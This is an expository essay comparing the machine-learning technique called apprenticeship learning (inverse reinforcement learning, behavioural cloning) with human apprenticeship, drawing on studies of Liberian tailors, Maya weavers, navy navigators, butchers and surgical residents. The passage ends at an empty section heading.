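# Apprenticeship learning in machine learning and apprenticeship among people

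## What apprenticeship means in a workshop and in machine learning

Apprenticeship is a way of learning a trade by working in it among people who already practise it. An apprentice in a tailor's shop sews parts of garments that customers will pay for, sits within sight of better tailors, and is told when a seam is crooked. In machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs derive their behaviour from data, "apprenticeship learning" instead means that a program computes how to do a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Abbeel and Ng gave the technique its classic form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). One of them drove a simulated car along a highway for two minutes, and their program learned from the recording to drive in the same style.

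The recording consisted of 1,200 snapshots, taken ten times a second, of which lane the car was in and how far away the closest car in that lane was. Nobody sat beside the program while it practised, no passenger depended on its driving, and it did not join any group. These differences from a human apprenticeship may not matter for getting a car to keep to its lane. They matter more when someone argues that machines could learn human values from people's behaviour, because calling the machine an apprentice makes this sound like something that happens in workshops every day.

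Apprenticeship learning, then, is a machine-learning technique and nothing else. Learning a trade by working in it among its practitioners is human apprenticeship.

### Terms from machine learning

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the learner may meet. "If the car ahead is closer than two lengths, move left; otherwise stay in lane" is a small policy for a highway. A policy may also give each possible action a probability.

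A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions, and the learner tries to maximize the total score. A reward function for highway driving might give one point for each second in the right lane and subtract 100 for a collision. Later points usually count for less. If each second's points are worth nine tenths of the previous second's, three seconds in the right lane earn 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 points instead of 3. A policy prescribes the action to take in each state, while a reward function describes how desirable it is to be in a state (McGill University lecture slides, 2024).

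Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a high total under a given reward function, typically by trial and error. A program can drive a simulated car thousands of times, add up the points from each run and shift towards the actions that earned more. But someone has to write the reward function first, and Abbeel and Ng thought that this was often the hard part. Although they could both drive, they could not say with confidence how to weigh a safe following distance, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes against one another. They reported that in practice engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. They added in a footnote that the "true" reward in driving is perhaps one's personal happiness. A program cannot use that as its reward function because it needs a formula over measurable things such as lanes and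 distances.

Demonstrations offer a way around the problem. A demonstration, also called a trajectory, is a recording of the situations an expert meets and the actions it takes while doing the task. For example, two minutes of driving, with position and steering logged, make one demonstration. The "expert" is whoever or whatever produced the recording, and need not be a skilled person. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) allow the expert to be a human operator, an existing control program or a set of historical data. In one of Abbeel and Ng's runs, the driver tried to hit as many other cars as possible, and the program learned that style as readily as it learned careful driving.

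A program can use demonstrations in two main ways, which Gammelli and colleagues explain with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. One is behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each recorded situation without inferring a reward function. The program fits a policy to pairs of situations and actions, making its predicted actions as close as possible to the expert's. If the expert turned right at a certain junction, the robot turns right there. At a junction the expert never visited, the robot has little information about which way to go.

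Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, assuming that the expert was pursuing that reward. The robot might infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs. It can then look for a policy that scores well by those preferences, and so choose a good route through streets the expert never drove.

The inference is inherently ambiguous because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem that *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls degeneracy. For example, a function that scores every situation zero fits any recording, because it makes all policies equally good, including the expert's. Ng and Russell therefore add a rule of thumb, which is to pick a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. This lets the program choose a function,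 but it does not establish that the driver had those preferences or was maximising a score at all.

### Terms from the study of human apprenticeship

The vocabulary for describing workshop apprenticeship comes from anthropology and social theory. Jean Lave, an anthropologist who had studied tailors' apprentices in Liberia, and Etienne Wenger, a learning theorist, set out much of it in their 1991 book *Situated Learning*. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* reprints some of the book's central passages.

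A community of practice is a group of people who share a kind of work and the standards for doing it. The tailors on one street form such a community if they roughly agree on what a properly finished buttonhole looks like. Lave and Wenger use the term "legitimate peripheral participation" for a newcomer's part in a community's real work, which the community accepts and which is minor at first. For example, the presence of a boy who sews buttons on trousers is legitimate because the tailors accept that he belongs there. His part is peripheral because a badly sewn button is easy to fix, and it counts as participation because the trousers are going to a customer.

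In the passages that New Learning Online reprints, Lave and Wenger present legitimate peripheral participation as a way of understanding learning, not as an educational form or a teaching technique. They make a "fundamental distinction between learning and intentional instruction", and so reject the common picture of apprenticeship as a master instructing a pupil. On this view, people can learn a great deal in a shop where nobody gives lessons. Newcomers gain skill as one part of a larger change, in which they become full participants in what the community does. Lave and Wenger contrast this with schooling, whose organisation, they argue, rests on the claim that knowledge can be taken out of its context.

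Their position is more a viewpoint than a finding. They say that learners "inevitably" take part in communities of practitioners, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute that claim. Finding out how well it describes a particular workshop would take fieldwork.

A norm is a standard of permitted conduct that a group upholds by responding to violations. For example, tailors on the same street might hold that nobody should call over a customer who is already talking to a neighbouring tailor. A sanction is the group's response to a violation, ranging from an awkward silence or a sharp word to exclusion, such as refusing to lend the offender an iron again.

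A sanction differs from a negative reward. A programmer can write a reward function that subtracts points for calling over a neighbour's customer, and a program trained on it may avoid the act more reliably than any tailor does. But the programmer sets the penalty in advance. When a tailor breaks the norm, other people judge how serious it was, the tailor can argue back, and the street's norm may change slightly as a result.

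### How machine learning borrowed the word

The word "apprentice" reached machine learning well before 2004, through expert systems, which were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. People had to extract those rules from the specialist and put them into the program, and in the 1980s researchers looked for ways to automate part of that work. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985) presented LEAP, which they called a learning apprentice for VLSI design, the design of chips with very large numbers of components. LEAP learned from the steps a designer took during ordinary work on a circuit.

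At the same conference, Smith, Winston and colleagues (1985) described a component of another "Learning Apprentice System" in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*. The system was meant to automate part of the initial construction of a knowledge base. They attached to each rule a record of the beliefs that justified it, so that after a failure the system could trace the faulty belief and repair the rule. Mitchell also co-wrote this paper, so the two systems are unlikely to have been independent inventions.

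Wilkins used the full phrase two years later in a doctoral thesis, *Apprenticeship Learning Techniques for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1987). Wilkins described apprenticeship learning as a form of learning by watching, in which a program tries to explain a human problem-solver's actions and learns as a by-product. His program, Odysseus, used an explicit account of how to solve a general class of problem, such as diagnosis, to learn the facts particular to one field, such as medicine.

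Wilkins also justified the name by comparison with human experts. He argued that they have no more powerful method than apprenticeship for refining and debugging what they know in fields like medicine, so an expert system should have the same capability. A profile of him, University of Illinois' *David C. Wilkins*, gives medical internship as the paradigmatic example. But interns do more than watch senior doctors. They also examine patients, propose treatments, get overruled and answer for mistakes. Since interns do all of these things at once, the success of internships cannot show that they learn mostly by watching, so it is a reason to copy internship as a whole rather than the watching alone.

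Ng and Russell's abstract names apprenticeship learning as one use for inverse reinforcement learning, then a new method, as a way "to acquire skilled behavior". They don't define the term there, as if readers would already know it. The other use they name is finding out what reward a natural system is pursuing. The McGill University slides give the foraging of bees and the singing of birds as examples.

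Abbeel and Ng then put the phrase "apprenticeship learning" in their title. They justify it with a single everyday example, writing that when teaching a young adult to drive, it is easier and more natural to demonstrate driving than to state the reward function. They cite no research on human apprenticeship, although Lave and Wenger's book had been in print for thirteen years. Their fourteen references cover robotics, control, optimisation and statistics, and the closest to human learning are two studies of how limbs move.

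Abbeel and Ng's example of the young driver supports the claim they need, which is that showing someone how to drive is easier than writing down a formula for it. It does not support the further idea that people become drivers by being shown. Teenagers learning to drive spend most of the hours at the wheel, while an adult in the passenger seat talks, points and occasionally reaches for the handbrake. They then take a test, and after that other motorists honk at their mistakes. Abbeel and Ng's proofs do not depend on the example, so these omissions do not affect them.

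The term "apprenticeship learning" is still used. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues call the whole field "imitation learning" and divide it into behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. They use "apprenticeship learning" only for one 2004 algorithm in the second branch, which they present alongside later relatives such as maximum margin planning. This is the strict sense, which covers Abbeel and Ng's method and its descendants, all of which search for a reward function under which the expert does well. The loose sense covers any learning from demonstrations. It is equally well established, since Abbeel and Ng themselves define apprenticeship learning as the task of learning from an expert and list "imitation learning" and "learning by watching" as other names for it. The McGill slides also join "apprenticeship learning" and "imitation learning" with a slash.

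A robot that only copies recorded steering movements is doing apprenticeship learning in the loose sense but not the strict one. Abbeel and Ng prove that, under stated assumptions, their program will do nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward function. The proof applies to their method and does not extend to every program that learns from recordings just because it can also be called apprenticeship learning.

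### Five questions for comparing the cases

A tailor's apprentice and a driving program differ in many ways, and five questions pick out the differences that affect what a learner can learn. None of the questions is about who the teacher is, because Lave and Wenger may well be right that much human apprenticeship happens without one. The answers need not separate humans from machines. A person who learns a craft by watching through a shop window has something in common with the 2004 driving program, and LEAP, working beside its chip designer, was in one respect closer to the tailor's apprentice.

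Abbeel and Ng's program received the snapshots, a simulator in which to try out policies, and a list of measurable features that the two researchers had chosen beforehand. An apprentice sees half-made and failed garments, overhears the bargaining, handles the cloth, and picks up things that nobody meant to show. The apprentice may also miss a lot if the master does the difficult cutting at home.

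A recording cannot respond to a learner's mistakes, so it also matters who does. It might be a master, another apprentice, or a customer who refuses a jacket. In the driving experiment, the response came from a researcher, who looked over the finished policies and picked one. A learner can find some errors alone, such as a badly cut sleeve that does not fit. Other results are wrong only because people in the trade will not accept them, and a learner who never hears from those people may have no way to find out.

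It also matters whether the learner's work affects anyone. Hemming trousers that somebody will wear does, but hemming a scrap of cloth or changing lanes in a simulator does not. When the work has real consequences, other people have a reason to watch the learner closely, but also to keep the learner away from expensive cloth.

Standing is harder to observe. It is the position others grant a learner: whether the learner may be in the room, ask why, object to a correction, and some day judge other people's work. Lave and Wenger's "legitimate" refers to the beginnings of standing. A learner's standing may not match its skill, because a group can refuse a capable person for reasons unrelated to ability, or keep an incompetent one because of family ties. So one has to ask what standing the learner has at the start and what standing it gains, separately from how skilled it becomes.

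By the end of its training, Abbeel and Ng's program had a policy for one simulated highway and a set of reward weights. Abbeel and Ng expressly did not claim that these weights were the driver's own. A tailor's apprentice who completes the training can make a pair of trousers, and may also have customers, a reputation to protect and opinions about other tailors' work.

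## Tailors' apprentices in Liberia

Lave's *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996) describes the tailors' shops in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, where she did fieldwork between 1973 and 1978. About 250 masters and apprentices from the Vai and Gola peoples worked there, in a poor spot at the edge of the business district. They mostly made ready-to-wear trousers, a pair or two at a time, on treadle sewing machines. The profit from one day's sales bought the cloth for the next few pairs, so the shops had little to spare for practice, and a spoiled pair left them with less to sell the next day.

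Lave writes in *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991) that several masters worked in each shop, and that each ran a business, made clothes and supervised apprentices. Many masters took on a new apprentice every few years. Lave explains that none could take on two beginners at once, because both would have filled the same role in the work. A beginner therefore often had a fellow apprentice a few years ahead to watch.

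Apprenticeship began and ended with a ceremony and lasted five years on average. The apprentices lived in their masters' households and worked in exchange for the chance to learn. Lave and Wenger draw on the anthropologist Esther Goody to explain how this formal arrangement arose. As trades multiplied in West Africa, families wanted their children to learn occupations that nobody at home practised. Children who would once have learned a livelihood from a parent instead entered a specialist's shop as complete newcomers.

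### From hemming to cutting

A tailor makes trousers by cutting the cloth, sewing the pieces together and finishing the garment with hems and buttons. Apprentices learned these stages in reverse. Once they could sew by hand, work the treadle machine and press clothes, they began by finishing garments that other people had cut and sewn. Then they learned to sew the pieces together, and later to cut the cloth. They went through the same sequence for each new type of garment, starting with hats and children's drawers and ending with a formal outfit, the Higher Heights suit.

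Lave thinks this order helps a beginner understand the work. An apprentice hemming a cuff handles the whole pair of trousers and becomes familiar with how it is put together. While sewing, the apprentice notices which edges join and in what order, and so sees why the cutter shaped the pieces as he did. The apprentice therefore knows what the pieces are for before starting to cut them.

The order also limits the damage from mistakes. An apprentice can unpick a crooked hem but can't repair cloth that has been cut too small. Lave notes that serious failures are rare as a result. A shop that could afford to make only the next few pairs of trousers had good reason to use this order even without a theory of learning. The order may have started as a way to save money, and apprentices would still have learned the same things from it.

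Lave divides the learning of each operation into two phases. In the "way in", the apprentice watches and tries the operation until they can produce a rough version. In the practice phase, the apprentice repeats the whole operation, including the parts they already do well.

A master tailor had to run a business and look after apprentices as well as cut and sew. Lave writes that apprentices learned to make a living and to see why a master deserved respect, while growing old and mature enough to become masters. At least 85 per cent of those who started an apprenticeship finished it and went on working as tailors.

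### Tests with trousers, string and wood

When Lave began, many researchers thought schooling gave people general understanding, while apprenticeship only taught them to repeat what they had seen. She devised a dozen experiments to test whether the tailors' skill carried over to unfamiliar problems.

Lave (1977), in *Tailor-made Experiments and Evaluating the Intellectual Consequences of Apprenticeship Training*, describes four of the tasks. In the first, tailors estimated in inches the waist sizes of two pairs of trousers, then the sizes of loops of string, straight lengths of string and pieces of wood. She got the idea from the tailors, who challenged one another to guess waist sizes. If making trousers had taught them to judge length in general, their experience should have helped them with the wood too.

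The second task had 18 problems in which the tailors worked out hip and fly measurements from a waist measurement, which was sometimes unusually large or small. The third task was arithmetic, partly in the form tailors used and partly in the style of a school book, with sums about buttons and spools of thread. In the fourth, the tailors picked which of three drawings was closest in its proportions to another drawing. Some drawings showed trousers and others geometric figures, and neither tailoring nor school had prepared anyone for this kind of question.

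Lave ranked the tasks by how familiar they would be from tailoring and, separately, from school. She predicted that tailoring experience would matter most for waistbands, less for string, and still less for wood. Schooling would matter only for the arithmetic, and neither would help with the drawings. Her preliminary results agreed with these predictions. The tailors' skill carried over, but less as the problems became less like tailoring.

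She gave no figures, so it isn't clear how quickly the advantage faded. Tailors with more experience were also older and perhaps better at tests of any kind. The design accounts for this, because a general advantage should have helped them with wood as much as with waistbands.

These results could not show how the tailors reached their answers. Lave (1980), in *What's Special about Experiments as Contexts for Thinking*, reports a second round of tests in which she recorded their methods. She could often tell where a method came from, because shops and schools taught different arithmetic procedures. Tailors who had been to school used school methods in the tests. Those who had learned arithmetic only in the shop used a laborious version of shop arithmetic, some of which they seemed to invent on the spot. Lave then went back to the shops to watch people calculate at work, and found that all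 of them used shop arithmetic, whether or not they had been to school.

She attributes the difference to what the tests ruled out. A tailor who is busy with a customer can pass a calculation to a colleague, and two people may work out the same sum to check it. If a similar job came up last week, the tailor can start from that answer and consider only what has changed. A rough figure is often good enough. In a test, the tailor had to work alone on an unfamiliar problem, and the only purpose was to get the exact answer.

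Lave's results don't fully support her later conclusion that all knowledge is tied to the situations in which people use it. In her experiment, the schooled tailors used methods from the classroom, and the others adapted shop methods to problems that no customer had brought them. People can evidently carry a method into a new setting, but their choice of method seems to depend on what kind of setting they take it to be.

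### How much the masters taught

In the usual picture of apprenticeship, an expert shows the apprentice how to do a task, watches the apprentice practise parts of it, and gradually hands over responsibility. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes apprenticeship this way and calls its main elements modelling, scaffolding, fading and coaching.

Lave went to Monrovia with similar expectations. In *Learning and Everyday Life*, a later collection of her essays, she recalls that the apprentices were plainly learning a lot, but she could not see it happening. She kept asking how they could learn to tailor if no one was teaching them.

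In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (1991), Lave argues that masters usually have little direct effect on learning as teachers, but matter because they let newcomers into the work. Drawing on her own field studies and others from West Africa, East Africa, Mexico and Hong Kong, she writes that apprenticeship usually involves no external tests and "little praise or blame". Progress is visible in the work itself. For example, everyone in the shop, including the apprentice, can see when a cuff hangs crooked.

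The master may rarely judge an apprentice tailor's work, but the apprentice can compare it with finished trousers, see other people's work in progress, and ask fellow apprentices questions. This complicates the contrast between a human apprentice whose master keeps correcting mistakes and a program that learns alone from recordings.

Lave's phrase about praise and blame summarizes several studies rather than counting remarks in the Monrovia shops. An observer who could not see the learning happen might also have missed a master's frown or a sleeve quietly taken back. But Lave had gone looking for teaching, so she had no motive to overlook it. The masters did supervise their apprentices, and Lave accepts that the workshop was an intentional form of education, since apprentices were there to learn the trade. She suspects that much of what outsiders credit to teaching happens among learners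 at similar stages, though she admits that researchers know too little about this.

Lave also says that teaching is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for learning. Yet her other main example, the training of lawyers at the al-Azhar mosque in nineteenth-century Cairo, involved a lot of teaching. She takes it from Timothy Mitchell's *Colonising Egypt* (1988). Students there learned among practising scholars of Islamic law, and lessons ran from just after dawn prayers until after evening prayer. The students sat in a circle, arranged by how well they knew the text. Lave objects to Mitchell's treating the masters as teachers, because they were practising law at the same time. But they could do both, and the example suggests that learning inside a profession is compatible with a full day of lessons.

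### Weavers, midwives and navigators

The psychologist Patricia Greenfield and her colleagues found much closer guidance among girls learning to weave in Nabenchauk, a Zinacantec Maya hamlet in southern Mexico. *History, Culture, Learning, and Development* (Greenfield, Maynard and Childs, 2000) compares two generations, 72 girls in all, aged 3 to 19. The researchers filmed each girl weaving for an hour. They filmed the first generation in 1970 and the second, mostly daughters, nieces and goddaughters of the first, in 1991 or 1993.

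To compare how closely teachers were involved, the researchers measured the share of time in which teacher and learner worked on the weaving together during a difficult step, such as passing the first crosswise thread through the lengthwise ones. They also measured how long each girl watched the teacher demonstrate. Childs recoded the 1970 films alongside the new ones so that a gradual change in her own standards would not be mistaken for a change in the weavers.

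In 1970 the teacher, usually the girl's mother, stayed close, gave instructions suited to what the girl could do, and helped before a serious mistake could happen. Every girl learned to weave. *Cultural Change and Human Development* (Greenfield, 1999) sums up these lessons with the image of four hands on the loom. *Beyond "Formal" versus "Informal" Education* (Strauss, 1984) cites the earlier research on these weavers as evidence that teaching outside school can involve many commands and comments.

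The mothers in 1970 therefore stepped in far more than Lave's account of the tailors would suggest. They did so mainly to prevent mistakes, so there were few to correct afterwards. A girl whose mother steps in before her threads tangle learns to weave properly but gets little practice untangling them.

By the early 1990s, girls were learning more independently and by trial and error. Many families had moved from farming into trade, and weavers were constantly inventing patterns instead of keeping to the four traditional ones. Greenfield and Childs had predicted the change in teaching before they went back. They argue that close guidance suited a community that wanted to preserve its patterns, and that trial and error became more suitable once the community began to value new ones.

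Their prediction came true, but comparing one hamlet at two dates cannot establish the cause. Greenfield and colleagues themselves mention the simpler possibility that a mother busy making cloth to sell may leave the teaching to another daughter. Mothers may also have helped more than usual because of the camera, although it was there for both generations.

Yucatec Maya midwives give even fewer lessons than the tailors. Lave relies on the anthropologist Brigitte Jordan, who describes how a girl whose mother or grandmother is a midwife picks up the work while growing up. The girl sits in the corner during a prenatal massage, hears stories about difficult births, and later runs errands and carries messages. After having a child herself, she may go along to a birth and support the woman in labour. If she decides to become a midwife, she starts paying closer attention, but she rarely asks questions.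 She gradually takes over the routine and tedious parts of the work. The last task she takes over is delivering the placenta, which people in Yucatán consider the most significant part.

Jordan's account suggests that people can learn a demanding occupation with hardly any formal teaching. But it covers only the girls who became midwives, so it gives little evidence of how many others watched the same work and learned much less. The future midwives also learned from more than observation. By the time a woman helped at a birth, she had given birth herself, and she was helping someone who could tell her if she was doing it badly.

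In the US Navy, by contrast, experienced sailors watch beginners closely. Edwin Hutchins studied quartermasters, the sailors who plot a ship's position, and Lave and Wenger reprint part of his account. When a novice stands watch at sea, a more experienced sailor monitors the work and can take over. When the ship enters a harbour, six people share the job, and novices move through the positions one after another, starting with measuring depths and taking bearings. As a result, many of their teammates have done the beginner's job and can recognise a beginner's mistake. Two chiefs told Hutchins that they preferred recruits with no previous training in the job because schools gave people bad habits.

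Correction by a master is therefore common in human apprenticeship but not universal. How much masters correct varies between trades, and in Nabenchauk it changed within a generation. It is more common for a learner to work near people who can recognise good work and step in if something goes badly wrong. A master may use that ability many times an hour or hardly ever.

It isn't clear what determines how often masters step in. One plausible factor is the harm a mistake can do, since an error in a harbour can put a ship aground, while a poor hem takes a few minutes to redo. But Carmiol and Cenko (2007) note in *Weaving Sociocultural Change and Cognitive Development Together* that almost all girls in Nabenchauk first play at weaving on toy looms, where mistakes do no harm, and in 1970 their mothers still guided them closely at the real loom. Greenfield's explanation, that close guidance preserves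 tradition, doesn't fit the tailors well, because they made a standard range of garments without much of it.

### Learning how a tailor behaves

A tailor has to know how to treat customers, colleagues and masters as well as how to sew. Lave argues that apprentices become skilled and come to see themselves as members of the trade through a single process. Wanting to be a tailor gives an apprentice a reason to care about sewing a buttonhole well. Learning to make the garments in order, from children's drawers to formal suits, also teaches the apprentice which clothes go with which occasions and social positions in Liberia.

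Lave describes a man who came into a shop and asked for a set of burial clothes, which none of the tailors there had made before. The clothes were simple and loose, and several apprentices had enough skill to make them, but nobody thought of asking one. The experienced masters talked it over and chose one of themselves.

An apprentice watching could learn how to make burial clothes, but also that a master should do an unfamiliar job like this and that masters consult one another about it. A recording of the chosen master's hands would show the cutting and sewing but not the decision about who should do it.

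Lave's claim is too strong if it means that skill and good conduct always occur together. A tailor can make excellent trousers and cheat customers, and people in the trade may know about both. Her examples support the weaker claim that apprentices often learn technique and conduct on the same occasions and from the same people, though they can learn one much better than the other.

Alcoholics Anonymous, a fellowship of people trying to stop drinking, is an unusual example because most of what a newcomer has to learn is conduct. Members tell their life stories at meetings, and newcomers gradually learn to describe their own past as an alcoholic's. Lave and Wenger quote research by Carole Cain, who found that experienced members usually build on the fitting parts of a newcomer's story when they tell their own, and ignore the rest. They usually do not correct the newcomer, but may do so if the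 newcomer's interpretation contradicts the group's beliefs.

The next speaker responds to the newcomer's story by taking up one part and leaving another alone, though nobody openly praises or blames it. The newcomer would not get this response from hearing a recording of a good story. The practice also shows that a group can have firm standards while rarely enforcing them openly. An observer who attended only a few meetings might conclude that members could say whatever they liked.

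The anthropologist Trevor Marchand studied craft training by working alongside minaret builders in Yemen and mud masons in Mali, and by training with woodworkers in London. In *Muscles, Morals and Mind* (2008) he argues that apprenticeship forms a person's character as well as teaching technical skill, and that craftspeople communicate much of what they know through their bodies rather than in words. Doing the work let him notice things that are hard to see by watching. But he could go home when the research was over, so his experience may not match that of a young labourer who depends on the master for a living.

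### Drudgery and exploitation

Apprenticeship lets people learn through useful work, but it also lets masters profit from cheap labour. Lave writes that apprenticeship in Europe and America has a "deservedly ugly reputation" for exploiting children and other newcomers. Some apprentices worked in conditions that she compares to slavery, under contracts called indentures that bound them to a master for years.

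She does not think this kind of learning requires exploitation. Her evidence from West Africa and Yucatán suggests to her that masters there had too little power over apprentices for the worst practices to develop. She also calls the Monrovia apprenticeship benign and says it gave very poor people a strong sense of their own worth.

This may be right, but the 85 per cent completion rate is weak evidence for it. An apprentice who lived in the master's household and had few other ways to make a living might have stayed even if treated harshly. The history Lave and Wenger take from Goody also includes a time when West African families exchanged children's labour through pawning and slavery, before apprenticeship took its present form.

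It is hard to tell from outside whether an apprentice who sews on buttons all day is starting to learn how trousers are made or just providing cheap labor. It becomes clearer over time, as the apprentice either moves on to the next task or doesn't. Tailors' apprentices in Monrovia went on to sewing and cutting, whereas some supermarket butchers' apprentices spent years at a wrapping machine and rarely got to cut meat.

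Masters can also keep knowledge to themselves. The sociologist Howard Becker, whose objections Lave discusses, argued that teaching is scarce in apprenticeship and that apprentices have to persuade someone to teach them. Lave replies that apprentices can usually learn by taking part in the work and from more experienced learners. Her reply is convincing for a room where everyone sews in plain sight, but it does not apply to an apprentice whose master does the important work elsewhere. She accepts Becker's other point, that the way employers organise work can keep apprentices away from much of the trade.

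Masters have some reason to hold back when teaching, because a well-trained apprentice eventually takes an older worker's place. Lave considers this tension fundamental, since the trade also needs newcomers to survive. In the al-Azhar example, too, a student's place in the circle reflected how well he knew the text, so a good student could move up by displacing another.

Lave and Wenger cite Jack Haas's study of apprentices in high-steel construction, whose older colleagues hazed them so roughly that they learned less. In the same passage, they warn that masters who treat apprentices only as pupils can also limit their learning, because they keep them from taking a real part in the work.

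Lave adds that where a trade exploits its apprentices, the exploitation is part of what they learn. Someone who puts up with years of hazing on a steel frame learns how to handle the beams and how the trade treats newcomers, and may later pass on both.

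## Human learners who could only watch

An apprentice tailor in Monrovia could see the work, do some of it and find out whether the result was good. These usually go together, so it is hard to tell how much an apprentice learns from each, but some learners have had one without the others. Supermarket butchers' apprentices in the United States worked in the trade but had no access to its main skill, because the journeymen cut the meat in another room. Trainee surgeons could watch robotic operations for hours but got little practice. In an experiment with stone tools, every learner practised, but only some had a tutor who could respond to what they did.

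### Butchers at the wrapping machine

Lave takes the butchers from Marshall's 1972 study of a union-sponsored programme that combined trade school with work in supermarkets. To prepare a lot of meat efficiently, a supermarket manager had the qualified butchers, called journeymen, specialise in short, repetitive tasks. He put the apprentices at the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful to him straight away. The journeymen worked in a separate cold room.

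Hemming trousers and wrapping meat are both safe last steps to give a beginner. The tailors' apprentices hemmed within sight of the sewing and cutting, while an apprentice at the wrapping machine could not see the butcher at work. The apprentice handled finished chops all day and could learn what a good one looked like, but not how the butcher had held the knife.

In Lave's terms, the butchers' apprentices were legitimate participants in the trade but not peripheral ones. They had the title of apprentice and their work went to real customers, but they didn't have even a minor part in cutting meat. She blames this partly on the pursuit of efficiency and the separation of related tasks into different rooms.

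The case shows that a learner can belong to a trade, and do useful work in it, without access to the skill that defines it. Apprentices who could not enter the cold room could not watch the cutting, try it or have anyone correct their attempts, so it is harder to tell from this case which of these losses held them back. The passage Lave quotes describes where the apprentices worked but does not measure how well they could cut meat. Even if the wrapping machine had been in the cold room, they would mostly have seen journeymen repeating a few cuts, since the manager had narrowed the journeymen's work too.

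### Surgeons who watched a robot operate

Surgical residents, qualified doctors training to be surgeons, have traditionally learned by the rule "see one, do one, teach one". *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes how this training changed when hospitals bought the da Vinci, a four-armed surgical robot. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent more than two years observing open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 others. He published the full study in 2019.

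SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reprints an article in which Beane counts 94 operations and 478 hours of observation. His 2018 article mentions hundreds of procedures, so it is unclear exactly how much he watched. At the other 13 hospitals, he spoke to senior surgeons and to residents whom those surgeons considered either high-performing or average, which let him ask what the better residents had done differently.

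Most open surgery requires more hands than one surgeon has. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) describes a resident he calls Kristen removing a patient's prostate. She leads while the senior surgeon guides her, and both have their hands in the patient for most of the operation. Kristen then closes the wound and lets a junior resident sew the last stitches.

Six months later Kristen assists at a robotic version of the operation. The senior surgeon sits at a console about 15 feet from the patient, controls all four of the robot's arms and does nearly everything himself. Kristen is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon can tap a screen and take back control.

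The 15 minutes come from an illustration, not a measured average. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery. That would roughly fit Kristen's two operations, but both figures are his own, and he does not explain how he got them.

Surgeons who operate with a robot no longer need a resident's help. In open surgery, the surgeon could not manage alone, so he had to let a resident take part even if he did not enjoy teaching. Tailors' apprentices were useful to their masters in much the same way. At a robot console, a beginner is slower than the surgeon and makes more mistakes, so handing over the controls is a favour to the beginner that may harm the patient.

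Residents did get feedback from their teachers. Beane reports that surgeons "helicopter taught", commenting often and publicly while a resident operated and taking control away at intervals. One resident said that losing the controls felt like being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap", whereas in open surgery a resident who has made a mistake is still working. These residents were told what they had done wrong but could not try again until the next operation, which made the corrections less useful.

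Residents also saw less of the surgeon's technique than in open surgery. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* points out that residents at a screen or the bedside can see the robot's instruments move but not the surgeon's hands or feet. They don't see the surgeon disengage the controls to reposition his hands, or press a pedal to switch to another arm. To copy what they see on the screen, they have to work out which movements produced it. Hours of watching may therefore teach a resident a good deal about the operation but much less about how to work the robot.

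### How a few residents learned anyway

Beane writes in his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, that "only a very few" residents became confident and competent with the robot. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery* gives his estimate as one in five at leading institutions. This is his judgement, not a test result. One senior surgeon told him that graduates of top programmes could not do robotic surgery because they had only watched, and that "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor". All the residents could legally perform it once they finished their training, whether or not they had learned how.

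Beane calls the successful residents' methods "shadow learning" because they went against the norms of surgical training and residents used them out of view. Some residents concentrated on robotics from medical school onwards, at the expense of their general training. SurgRob worried about this because when a robotic operation goes wrong, the surgeon may have to pull the robot away and open the patient up by hand, which these residents had practised least.

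Others rehearsed on simulators and with videos. One resident watched an hour-long recording of a single procedure about 200 times, but Beane found that videos were of limited help. Surgeons had often made recordings public because the operation was a particularly good example, which meant nothing had gone wrong. A resident could study them for weeks without seeing anyone nick a blood vessel, seal it and carry on. Programs that copy recordings of good performances have a similar weakness.

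Simulators gave residents practice controlling the instruments, and a resident who looked fluent might get more time in real operations. But the software often ran only on the hospital's actual console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it when the operating room was empty. Senior surgeons also complained that the simulators included too few of the ways one problem leads to another.

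The remaining method was to operate on patients with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked for famous surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others moved temporarily to departments with less robotic experience. According to Beane, the senior surgeons there were less able to spot flaws in a resident's robotic work and sometimes asked the resident for advice.

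These residents gave up some expert correction to get practice, which suggests that practice was what they lacked most. In a talk transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site, Beane says that successful learners still made sure an expert was nearby to give advice and prevent a catastrophe. They could also see for themselves when a patient started bleeding.

Beane's study cannot show how much of the successful residents' skill came from practice, because surgeons gave more console time to residents who already operated well and who might have done better than the others with the same number of hours. Robohub's *Beyond safety is robotic surgery sustainable* adds that a cut in residents' working weeks from 120 hours to 80 had also reduced the number of operations they performed, so the robot did not cause all of the lost practice. The residents were also not pure observers, since they knew anatomy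 and had years of other surgical training. Most of them failed to learn, by watching, a new way of doing a job they partly knew.

### Measurements from the console

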